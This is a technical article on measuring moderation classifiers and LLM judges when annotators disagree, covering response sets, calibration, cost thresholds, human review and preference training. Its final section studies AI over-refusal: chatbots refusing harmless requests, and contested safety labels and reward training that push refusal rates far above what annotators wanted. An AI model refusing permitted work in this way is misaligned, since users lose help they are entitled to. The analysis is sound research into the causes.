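Estimates of how much content was toxic were even more sensitive. At a cutoff of 0.5, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments. Some increase was expected, since extra acceptances of "toxic" can only raise a comment's score. But doubling is surprising, because a comment could cross the cutoff only if at least 47% of its raters had already chosen "toxic". About as many comments must have been in the narrow band just below the cutoff as above it. A developer can check for this by counting the items near the cutoff before publishing an estimate.

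### The published results

The published paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The tasks included toxicity, the fluency and factual consistency of summaries, and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers sampled each judge ten times per item to estimate its forced choices and its response sets. They again simulated the human response sets, this time using the range of β they had found among the judges.

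The judges differed widely in how they made forced choices. For the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Across the experiments, validation based on forced choice selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the two methods sometimes agreed. On one dataset about whether sentences follow from each other, the judge with the best Cohen's kappa also had the lowest prevalence bias. But on the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a measure of divergence, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest bias. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

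The most reliable measure was the mean squared error between the judge's response-set shares and the raters'. For one yes/no item, the squared error is

(J_yes − H_yes)² + (J_no − H_no)²,

where J and H are the shares of the judge's and the human raters' response sets that include each answer. For the comment in the table, both human shares are 0.8. A judge with shares of 0.7 and 0.9 has an error of 0.02. A judge that accepts only "yes" has an error of 0.68, even though it would match the majority label in the first row.

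A developer needs response sets for only part of the test set. About 100 items with both a single-choice rating and a response set were enough to estimate how the remaining ratings would convert, and choosing judges by the estimated measure worked almost as well as choosing them by the exact one. For simple questions, response sets may also save annotators some effort because they don't have to settle on one option, according to the code page that lguerdan published under the paper's title. Long lists of options may take more time.

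For developers who have only forced-choice ratings, the paper recommends KL divergence from the human distribution to the judge's. It did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The code page recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. Since the researchers' advice varies, these developers should calculate both and be suspicious if the best judge differs between them.

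### What divergence and correlation reward

Cross-entropy and KL divergence reward a classifier for reproducing the annotators' vote shares. If p is the share of annotators who answered "yes" and q is the classifier's score, the KL divergence from the annotators to the classifier is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Swapping p and q usually gives a different number, so a report has to state the direction. In the direction shown, the penalty grows very large when the classifier gives almost no probability to an answer that some annotators chose. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which makes it symmetric and keeps it finite.

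A low divergence doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose 49% of annotators call a post unsafe and the system blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. A classifier that scores the post at 0.51 has a divergence of 0.0008 but blocks it, against the majority, while one that scores it at 0.05 has a divergence of 0.80 but correctly lets it through. Gordon and colleagues make the related objection that a classifier could match every distribution perfectly and many people would still dislike its decisions, because a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up.

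A developer may also want to know whether the classifier is uncertain about the items people disagree about. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik measured this in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) by correlating the entropy of a model's scores with the entropy of the annotators' votes. They trained models on majority labels for emotions, film reviews and hate speech, and compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. The best was an ensemble, which averages the scores of several separately trained models. Its correlation was about 0.22 for emotions and 0.21 for film reviews, and all the techniques did much worse on hate speech. Models trained on soft labels averaged between 0.29 and 0.38.

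Part of the weakness may come from the test data. Each hate speech post had about three annotators, too few to distinguish more than two levels of entropy. Even a perfect model of public disagreement would therefore correlate only modestly with their votes.

The choice of measure affected which technique looked best. Label smoothing brought the models' scores much closer to the annotators' distributions than ensembles did, but its correlation with disagreement was lower. That fits Kohli's finding that smoothing does little to identify disputed items. Correlation also has a limitation, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more popular. If 70% of annotators answered "minor" for the pupil, a classifier that gives a score of 0.3 is wrong but has the same entropy as the annotators' answers.

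### Agreement with each group

An average can also hide which raters the classifier disagrees with. If it agrees with 90% of the labels from a group of 80 raters and 50% of those from a group of 20, its overall agreement is 82%. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, a classifier that labeled the chatbot's reply safe would agree with most of the White raters but a minority of the Black raters.

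Measuring agreement by group shows such gaps, but it doesn't establish how large a gap is acceptable or whose judgment should prevail. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences without answering those questions. They also caution against assuming that a group's average predicts its members' views. Demographic differences matter in toxicity judgments, but they don't consistently explain why annotators disagree on less socially charged tasks, such as rating how similar two words are.

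Equal agreement across groups is a poor goal in itself, because a developer can reach it by making the classifier worse for the group it serves best. The agreement figures are more useful for finding the conversations that cause a gap, so that someone can read them and decide whether to change the policy, the classifier or neither.

### Disagreement deconvolution

Some recorded disagreement is annotator inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Gordon and colleagues developed disagreement deconvolution to remove this noise and then estimate the share of people who would agree with each classifier decision.

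The method uses each annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. The developer first estimates the probability that a single recorded label differs from the primary one. Many crowdsourced datasets repeat some questions to check attention, and the developer can estimate the probability from those repeats. If a dataset has no repeats, the developer approximates it from patterns in the table of labels by item and annotator. The developer then compares the classifier's decision on each item with every annotator's estimated primary label instead of with one gold label.

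The arithmetic is simple if everyone has the same probability f of departing from their primary label on a yes/no question. When a share p of annotators have "yes" as their primary label, the recorded share is

r = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, so p = (r − f)/(1 − 2f).

If each yes-or-no answer has an independent probability f of differing from the person's usual answer, two answers from the same person will differ with probability 2f(1 − f). If they differ 25% of the time, f is about 0.15. Correcting for these errors reduces a recorded minority of 30% to about 22%, and a recorded minority of 15% to almost zero.

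Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a popular toxicity task on which models had reached a ROC AUC of 0.95. (ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.) They also tested a hypothetical classifier that predicts every gold label correctly, and even it reached only 0.73 against the annotators' primary labels. Scores for standard object recognition hardly changed, because people rarely disagree about which objects are in a picture.

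The oracle's score is useful as a ceiling. If a classifier scores 0.72 on the toxicity task and the oracle scores 0.73, a better model will hardly help, and the developer should work on the question or the policy instead. Gordon and colleagues show that developers can estimate the ceiling before they collect a full dataset.

A classifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other without judging any better than they do, so agreement between annotators is not a ceiling, although it is commonly treated as one. If 70% of readers consider the pupil a minor, two random readers will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a classifier that always answers "minor" will agree with a random reader 70% of the time.

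Deconvolution doesn't correct for forced choice. Suppose each of the 60% who accept both answers would, if asked repeatedly, choose "yes" 80% of the time. Their primary label is then "yes", and the estimated share of "yes" becomes 80%. If they would each choose "yes" only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 20%. Deconvolution therefore widens the gap between the two cases from 42 percentage points in the recorded answers to 60. The method treats wavering as noise around a settled opinion, but these annotators waver because they find both answers reasonable.

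### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's score into a set of answers that should include an annotator's label a chosen percentage of the time. A developer who wants 90% could proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 items that the classifier hasn't trained on, each with a label from one randomly chosen annotator.
2. For each item, compute a non-conformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the annotator's label. A high score means the label was a surprise.
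3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.72.
4. For a new item, keep every answer whose non-conformity score would be 0.72 or less, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 0.28.

If the classifier gives "minor" a probability of 0.70 for the pupil, "adult" has a probability of 0.30 and both answers stay in the set. If the probability of "minor" is 0.95, only "minor" stays in the set.

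The 90% coverage holds on average, if new items and annotators resemble those in the calibration set. Coverage could be 97% on clear items and 60% on disputed ones. It also depends on the calibration labels. Calibrating on majority votes would produce sets that usually contain the majority's answer, which is easier than containing the answer of a random individual.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) applies the idea to content moderation, but uses it to profile models and annotators together, much as a recommendation system profiles viewers and films. It builds the profiles from non-conformity scores computed for every combination of model, annotator and item. The profiles can show that a model consistently diverges from particular annotators, which an overall accuracy figure would not.

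A conformal set differs in meaning from a response set, though the two can look alike. The pupil's set contains both answers because the classifier can't confidently predict which one an annotator will choose. Annotators nearly always choose "adult" for the person at the station, so a well-trained classifier will return a set containing only "adult", even though the story leaves the age open.

### More items or more annotators

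A fixed budget can buy a few labels on many items or many labels on a few items. The better choice depends on what the developer wants to estimate.

For an average, such as the mean share of raters who would call a chatbot's replies unsafe, more items are better. With n items and k raters per item, the variance of the estimate is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk),

where σ_b² is the variance of the true shares between items and σ_w² is the average variance between raters on the same item. The budget fixes nk, so only n can reduce the total. Suppose the mean share is 30%, the true shares have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the developer can afford 3,000 labels. One label on each of 3,000 items gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Thirty labels on each of 100 items give 3.1.

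Collecting only one label per item can make any measurement that uses a cutoff very inaccurate. If 30% of people would call each reply unsafe, no reply reaches a cutoff of 0.5, but with one rater per reply, about 30% of replies will appear to reach it. Using more raters per reply reduces this error, but adding more replies doesn't. In a simulation in the earlier version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper, decisions based on a single rating differed from those based on the full population of raters for 30% of items.

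A sensible compromise is to divide the budget between two samples. A large sample with one or two labels per item can estimate averages, while a few hundred items with 20 or more raters each can be used for measures that depend on the distribution of labels. The second sample is also the better one for collecting response sets and for recruiting enough raters from each group to compare groups.

### A reporting template

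Two classifiers tested on 800 clear items and 200 disputed ones can both have an overall accuracy of 88% but perform differently on each group. If one matches the majority on 97% of the clear items and 52% of the disputed ones, and the other on 90% and 80%, the second makes more than three times as many mistakes on the clear items. A useful report therefore gives separate results for clear items, disputed items and policy conformity.

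| Part | Which items belong | What counts as right | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear items | At least 90% of raters accept the same answer and no other | That answer | False positives and false negatives, as separate rates |
| Disputed items | All the others | No single answer | Mean squared error against response sets, decision consistency at a stated cutoff, agreement with each group, and the oracle's score |
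| Policy conformity | Any item for which trained reviewers can name the clause that decides it | The verdict under that clause | Error rates for each clause, and the results of the policy-invariance test |

The report should also give the exact question, how many raters judged each item, who they were, and whether they could select more than one answer. Judge models need repeated runs because their scores for the same text vary between runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found this variation across several text-generation tasks. Reporting the range over five runs is more informative than reporting only the best run.

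Human ratings, not the classifier's own uncertainty, should determine which items count as disputed. Alies and colleagues compared the 100 film-review sentences that each of three techniques ranked as most uncertain, and only 18 sentences appeared on all three lists. A developer who sorted items by uncertainty would get a different test set with each technique, and items the classifier got wrong with high confidence would be counted as clear.

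Even with 20 raters, the sorting is imperfect. If 80% of all potential raters accept only "unsafe" for some item, a panel of 20 will count it as clear about 21% of the time. The developer can check how much this matters by repeating the analysis with a stricter requirement, such as unanimity.

The policy part overlaps with the other two. A classifier's answer of "minor" for the pupil is correct under the invented clause but differs from the judgment of 30% of readers, and the report should include both results. A verdict on the age of the person at the station can be right or wrong only in the policy part, and only if the policy has a default for characters of unstated age.

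## Choosing thresholds and actions for unclear cases

A verdict of "minor" or "unsafe" has no effect until a developer decides what the system will do with it. Developers usually decide by comparing how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. This method works well when an item either violates the policy or doesn't, but it needs changes when no fact determines whether it does.

### The cost rule

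Let p be the probability that an item violates the policy, A the cost of allowing a violation and B the cost of blocking a permitted item. If correct decisions cost nothing, allowing the item has an expected cost of pA and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when pA > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p > B / (A + B).

If wrongly allowing an item is as bad as wrongly blocking it, the threshold for blocking is a 0.5 probability of harm. If wrongly allowing it is 50 times worse, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the system should block an item that has a 97% chance of being harmless.

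Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an example of this caution. The company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, and calls these the "safety margin".

The same costs can guide the choice of classifier. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models and specialized guards on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. Hu's cost formula is

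R = (1 − π)FA + πλMiss,

where π is the share of traffic that is harmful, FA is the share of benign items flagged, Miss is the share of harmful items passed, and λ is A/B. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, flagged 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Hu finds it the best choice when at most 5% of traffic is harmful. But if π is 0.05 and the errors are equally bad, OLMo costs 0.12, while a filter that blocks nothing costs 0.05. A developer should always include that option in the comparison. Some of Hu's benign items come from a benchmark designed to provoke false alarms, so OLMo would probably look better on ordinary traffic.

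### Calibration

The cost rule assumes that p is accurate. If a classifier is calibrated, about 2 in 100 of the items it scores at 0.02 are violations. Researchers usually report expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The six general-purpose models in Hu's study had ECEs between 0.13 and 0.37, and all were overconfident.

A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), by a number T fitted on labeled items. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu notes that the correction changes no decisions, which is true only at a threshold of 0.5. With T at 2.7, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.15, so a threshold of 0.02 would allow the item before correction and block it afterward. An overconfident classifier with a low threshold therefore allows some items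 that its developer intended to block.

Calibration also depends on how common violations are. If half the test items are violations but only 1% of real traffic is, a score of 0.5 that is calibrated on the test set corresponds to a probability of about 0.01 in use. The developer therefore has to calibrate on a sample of real traffic.

An audit of nine guard models, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), had already found overconfidence. In Hu's newer comparison, four guards were better calibrated than the general models, averaging 0.13 against 0.205 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data. But good calibration did not ensure good detection. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because their policies cover fewer kinds of harm. Conversely, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard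 and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards it tested but had less reliable confidence. Qwen3Guard also made many more mistakes at over 90% confidence than the best-calibrated model. Such mistakes are especially dangerous because a system that reviews only low-confidence items will never catch them.

### Costs when there is no fact

If the score for the pupil in the last year of school is only the share of readers who pictured a minor, it can't be used as p. At a threshold of 0.02, the system would block any character whom more than one reader in fifty pictured as a minor, probably including many ordinary adults.

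The harms being weighed have to be outcomes that can actually happen, such as a reader's distress. Suppose a share r of readers would picture a minor, each such reader's distress counts as a harm of size a, and losing the scene counts as a harm of size b. Allowing the scene does ra of harm on average. Blocking it does b of harm whatever readers would have pictured, because the writer loses the scene either way. Blocking does less harm when r > b/a. If a is smaller than b, this rule never blocks, even if every reader pictures a minor. A company that wants to block such scenes anyway needs a different reason, such as the law or a principle it won't trade against other harms.

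Legal exposure depends on what a court would decide. That decision does have a probability, but the probability can differ greatly from the share of people who would say that an image conveys a child. If that share is 30%, a panel of eleven voting by majority would say so only about 8% of the time, and if it is 70%, about 92% of the time. Real juries deliberate, so these figures only illustrate why a developer can't substitute one number for the other.

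For a policy-reading classifier, p can be the probability that the company's final decision-maker would apply the clause. The developer can check estimates of p by sending a sample of items to that person. The original cost rule then works again, but A is now the cost of breaking the company's own rule, and the company has to estimate that cost.

Blocking a legitimate request does less harm when the user can rephrase it, so the same score may justify blocking in one product and allowing in another.

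### More than two actions

Many systems have other options besides allowing and blocking.

| Action | Main cost | When it suits an unclear item |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Harm if the content breaks the rule | The possible harm is small |
| Block | Lost legitimate work | The possible harm is severe and no milder action prevents it |
| Ask a clarifying question | Delay, and the risk of a false answer | The user knows the missing fact or can decide it |
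| Answer with limits | The part left out | The possible harm comes from one part of the request |
| Send to human review | Staff time and a longer wait | The reviewer has evidence or authority that the model lacks |

Clarifying questions work unusually well for fiction, because a writer who answers "She's 34" makes it true. Asking would settle the case of the person waiting for a train, but it would do little for the childlike 25-year-old, whose age is already stated. A limited answer could describe two people meeting at the station without anything sexual, so their ages would no longer matter under the rule.

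Another limited action is to switch models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When the classifier fires, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. This reduces B, because the user still gets an answer. If B is a fifth as large for a fallback as for a refusal, the threshold in the 50-to-1 example falls from 0.02 to 0.004, provided that the weaker model can't give the harmful help. A milder action can therefore justify more frequent triggering, though users may dislike being switched more often.

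OpenAI applies a similar principle to its fast first-stage classifiers for biology and self-harm. It can set them to catch as much as possible, because a flag only sends the content to Safety Reasoner.

### Graded labels

A developer can also train the classifier to return more than two labels. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guards that label content "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". To create the middle label, the team split the training data in half and trained strict and lenient models on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. They then applied each half's models to the other half and labeled an item "controversial" if the verdicts conflicted.

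In strict mode, the system treats controversial items as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. The 8B model's F1 on ToxicChat was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, a benchmark with a stricter policy, strict mode scored higher, with 91.4 against 76.0. The report's average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older guard, PolyGuard. The controversial label is still useful to a company that knows which mode fits its policy, but the 90.0 average depends on already having that knowledge.

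"Controversial" here means that changing the mix of training examples changed the verdict, not that people disagree or that the text is ambiguous.

Severity needs its own label because a high score doesn't mean the content is very harmful. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) defined four levels of harm for each of 11 topics and found that a model's probability of "unsafe" was only weakly related to the level. The difference matters for a rule based on expected harm. An item with a 90% chance of causing one unit of harm has an expected harm of 0.9, while an item with a 5% chance of causing 100 units has an expected harm of 5. A system that acts on probability alone would wrongly prioritize the first item.

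### Selective prediction

Selective prediction lets a classifier abstain on items where its confidence is low. Coverage is the share of items it still classifies. Lower coverage should mean fewer mistakes, but only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong.

*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) tested abstention on 3,200 posts labeled for hate speech. A model trained on majority labels could classify 88% of the posts at 85% accuracy, 69% at 90% accuracy, and 48% at 95% accuracy. A version trained on soft labels, which reflect annotator disagreement, could classify only 32% at 95% accuracy. Training on disagreement therefore doesn't guarantee better abstention, at least when each post has five or fewer annotators.

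Their own method predicts how individual annotators would label a post, combines those predictions, and abstains if the result is far from the classifier's scores. It is also more likely to abstain when those scores are close to an even split, because otherwise a classifier that correctly predicted an evenly divided crowd would still choose a side. The method gave almost no improvement on the original data. On three unfamiliar datasets, it did better than relying on the classifier's confidence alone, but the researchers reported results for the annotator groups that worked best on each dataset, so a developer should expect a smaller improvement.

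The choice of model made a large difference in Hu's newer results. Sending reviewers the half of the items that the model was least confident about reduced the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. OLMo's error rate on the remaining items was still 24.7%. These are small models by current standards, and few services could review half of their traffic.

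When violations are rare, reviewing the items most likely to be violations may be better than reviewing the most uncertain ones. *NaijaHate* (2024) estimated that reviewing the 1% of Nigerian tweets that a classifier ranked highest, about 9,200 a day, would find 60% of the hateful ones. That workload is realistic for a small team, but the other 40% of hateful tweets would remain online.

### What a human reviewer can add

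Khurana and colleagues point out that abstention implicitly assumes a more accurate fallback. Suppose a review adds a fixed loss c and the reviewer always finds the right answer. Review then has the lowest expected loss when c is less than both pA and (1 − p)B. With A = 50, B = 1 and c = 0.5, the system should allow items with p below 0.01, review those between 0.01 and 0.5, and block the rest. If c is greater than AB/(A + B), here 0.98, review is never the best action.

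For an indeterminate attribute, such as the age of the person at the station, the reviewer has no more information than the model. Paying c for review to find the answer is a waste, because the company still faces the original choice afterward. Review can be worth the cost when the attribute is a hidden fact that the reviewer can look up.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) has the model distinguish two reasons for uncertainty. Items with "inconclusive evidence" go to a senior reviewer, while an "inconclusive definition" prompts a change to the policy. Changing the policy is sensible, but sending an item to a senior reviewer makes sense only if someone could obtain more evidence. Otherwise, the policy's default should apply.

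The researchers also trained a small model to predict when the main model was wrong, using the main model's probabilities, stated confidence and reasons for uncertainty. With GPT-4o mini on a public moderation dataset, this reduced the number of reviews to 148, from 331 with the best simple confidence measure. They report that costs fell from $132 to $38, but their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, first by leaving the error out of the missed errors and then by subtracting its cost from the cost of the review. At the costs they assumed, the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The total cost would be roughly $120, only slightly less than the $127 cost of having no reviews. The method chooses items for review much more efficiently, but it saves little over trusting the model when a review costs 64% as much as a mistake.

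Review has other benefits even if it reveals no new facts. A reviewer with authority can make a decision that the company will defend, and can turn it into a precedent. Decisions become more consistent if later cases follow the precedent. Without one, review could make them less consistent, because different reviewers will fill the same gap in the policy differently. Review also lets users appeal by explaining the context to someone who can change the result. These benefits don't require a person to look at every unclear item, so it would usually be better to reserve reviewers for appeals and for cases that expose a gap in the policy.

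### Equally good classifiers with opposite verdicts

Appeals matter partly because a verdict may depend on random choices made during training. Several models can be about equally accurate overall but give opposite verdicts on the same item, which is called predictive multiplicity. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to a reference model's. At least two of these versions disagreed on 34% of test items. For a second classifier, with 16 versions, the figure was 24%.

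Gomez and colleagues compare this to judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases, which exaggerates the problem. An item counts as disputed if even one of the 35 versions differs from the rest, so the 34% figure tends to rise as researchers train more versions. Two randomly chosen versions disagreed on 8.3% of items, which is a better estimate of how many verdicts would change if a company retrained its model. On a typical disputed item, about 86% of versions gave the same verdict. The datasets were also deliberately difficult. Still, 8.3% is a lot of decisions to leave to a random seed, and the versions disagreed on some items that human annotators had judged unanimously.

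*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that multiplicity may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because many different models make largely the same predictions about reoffending. It also argues that knowing where models disagree can help people decide what to do about the disagreement.

Some disagreements between models are systematic. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to two related models, Llama Guard and Llama 4. Llama Guard passed many posts that Llama 4 labeled as rude or as containing nudity, including insults that the policy explicitly covered. Retraining with another seed would probably not remove this disagreement.

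A developer can reduce differences caused by the seed by training five versions and taking the majority verdict. On an item with an 86% to 14% split, a single version gives the minority verdict 14% of the time, but a majority of five does so only about 2% of the time. Items near an even split will remain unstable, so the developer can treat them as unclear. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) uses disagreement similarly, sending a message to review when multilingual versions of it lead to different decisions.

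### How errors build up over a conversation

A small error rate per message can mean a large error rate per conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of permitted turns, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in n turns is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1%, about 26% of 30-turn conversations are interrupted. If separate classifiers with that error rate check each request and each reply, the figure is about 45%. To interrupt only 1% of 30-turn conversations with a single check per turn, the classifier would need an error rate of about 0.03%.

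Errors are correlated in practice. If all the wrong flags occurred in a few conversations about toxicology, most users would never see one, but a toxicologist might be unable to use the product. An average over all traffic would not show this difference, so developers should measure interruptions per conversation, with separate figures for the professions most likely to trigger the filter.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier set of classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that this and the computing power they needed limited their use. If each turn had an independent 0.38% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 11% of 30-turn conversations would be interrupted. The true figure could be much lower, since some of the refusals were presumably correct.

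In its 2026 announcements, Anthropic reports changes in error rates more than the rates themselves. After rewriting the rules for its biology classifier and retraining it, the company measured about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in tests. The benefit to users depends on the starting rate. If the classifier had originally flagged 20% of ordinary biology questions, it would now flag 3%, and a student who asked 30 of them would still have a 60% chance of at least one fallback. Anthropic's system card for the later Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable at cybersecurity.

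Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better model can reduce both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

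## How contested labels teach a model to refuse

A chatbot can refuse a harmless request even when no filter has flagged it, because it learned during training which requests to refuse. Contested labels can contribute to this when annotators disagree about whether a request is harmful and the dataset keeps only the "harmful" label. The developer uses that label to decide which of two responses the model should prefer, and the model learns to refuse that request and others that resemble it.

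### From a split vote to a preference

*ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 people whether various chatbot requests were toxic. One request was for help making a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop. Half the participants considered it benign, and the other half suspected diploma fraud. If one person had changed sides, a majority vote would have labeled the request simply "safe" or "harmful".

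*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that forced choice can hide some of the disagreement before the vote. The vote then hides whatever disagreement remains. Oesterling and colleagues list items that their judge models disagreed on, such as requests for unsafe content framed as hypothetical. These items come from two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, and each still has a single "ground truth" label.

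The label on a request can decide whether a model learns to answer or refuse it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the language model, describes how the developers built pairs of responses for safety training. For harmful prompts, the preferred response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe. For safe prompts, the preferred response was a safe answer and the rejected one was a refusal that the developers had produced on purpose. There was no third class for unclear prompts. Under this recipe, labeling the replica degree request "safe" would teach the model not to refuse it, and labeling it "harmful" would teach the model not to help, but neither pair would record the vote behind the label.

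Disagreement between labelers doesn't always change which response is preferred. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used three additional judge models to relabel 2,400 responses to legal questions, then rebuilt the preference pairs from the new labels. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and switched in 1.2%. Safety pairs are probably more likely to switch when their order depends on one label for the prompt, as in NVIDIA's recipe.

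### How reward models treat split votes

Many developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a refusal to an answer. If the reward model learns from every vote, the gap between the scores should settle at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If it learns only from the majority vote, the gap keeps growing, for the same reason that hard labels make a classifier overconfident.

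*Diverging Preferences*, by a separate team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024), gave the first detailed account of these splits. The team obtained the individual votes behind two datasets and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Much of the disagreement was about style, especially length. Only about 5% of the disagreements were between a response that complied and one that refused, as when a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. In MultiPref, another 20% were between two differently worded refusals.

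Reward models barely distinguished split votes from clear ones. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify the divisive pairs. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including those trained on every annotator's vote. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards instead of a single number did better, scoring up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but they would still miss many disputes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work with four datasets that preserve the split votes.

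Even if the reward model represented the split perfectly, the chatbot would not preserve it. Reward training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. In theory, training multiplies the odds of refusing over answering by exp(gap/β). With a gap of 0.85 and a typical β of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 4,800. A model that initially refused the request 1% of the time would end up refusing about 98% of the time, although 30% of annotators wanted an answer. Real training often stops well short of this point, but it still pushes the model toward refusal.

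Contested labels can also teach a model to comply. When annotators were split between complying and refusing, a judge model in *Diverging Preferences* favored the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who used this judge to label pairs might get a model that complies too often. Contested labels therefore cause over-refusal only if the person or model breaking ties tends to favor refusing.

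### The same pairs with different labels

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) tested how much the choice of labels matters. They had a Llama model record attributes of each prompt and response, such as the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules convert the attributes into verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines the preferred response. Anyone who disputes a preference can see which attribute or rule produced it.

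Changing a single attribute can reverse which response is preferred. Suppose a student asks how a poison damages the liver, and the candidate responses are an answer and a refusal. If the model records an educational purpose and no request for a method or steps, the rules class the answer as "helpful compliance" and the refusal as "unjustified", so the answer wins. If the model instead records a request for steps, the same answer becomes "harmful compliance" and the refusal becomes "justified", so the refusal wins.

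The steps attribute was also the least accurate of the six that the researchers checked against human raters. On 182 prompts, the model wrongly recorded a request for steps 43 times and never missed one. On sensitive topics, those errors can only favor refusal. Errors in another attribute, educational purpose, mostly favored answering, because the model often recorded an educational purpose where the raters had not.

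The researchers then had the same Llama model judge the responses directly, without the recorded attributes. The two methods preferred the same response in 350 of 443 pairs and disagreed on the other 93. Every pair contained one refusal and one response that did not refuse, so each disagreement changed whether training favored refusing. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 4 12B five times on each set of labels, using direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.

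| | Rule-based labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of "benign" prompts | 40.5% | 45.6% |
| Refusals of toxic prompts | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| Responses to benign prompts cut off at the length limit | 70.6% | 66.1% |

Refusal rates on benign prompts differed by 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 5.5 across the training runs. The difference on toxic prompts was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the pairs, the model and the training settings were the same, the difference on benign prompts is good evidence that the labels alone can change how often a model refuses.

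The lower refusal rate doesn't show that users would get more complete or useful answers, because Lyu and Rahmani stopped each response after 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and a program searched only the first 400 characters for refusal phrases. The pairs came from a pool already selected through the rule-based method, so the result isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. The researchers also designed the comparison after seeing their main results, and the interval reflects only variation between training runs, not between models or datasets.

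The study also doesn't isolate contested items. One language model produced both sets of labels, and there are no human votes on the pairs, so it is unclear which of the 93 reversals involved real disputes. The comparison doesn't show whether training on either set made Gemma refuse more than it did before.

### Why refusal spreads to similar requests

*XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process. It attributed false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning models react too strongly to particular words. Newer experiments have examined how this develops during training.

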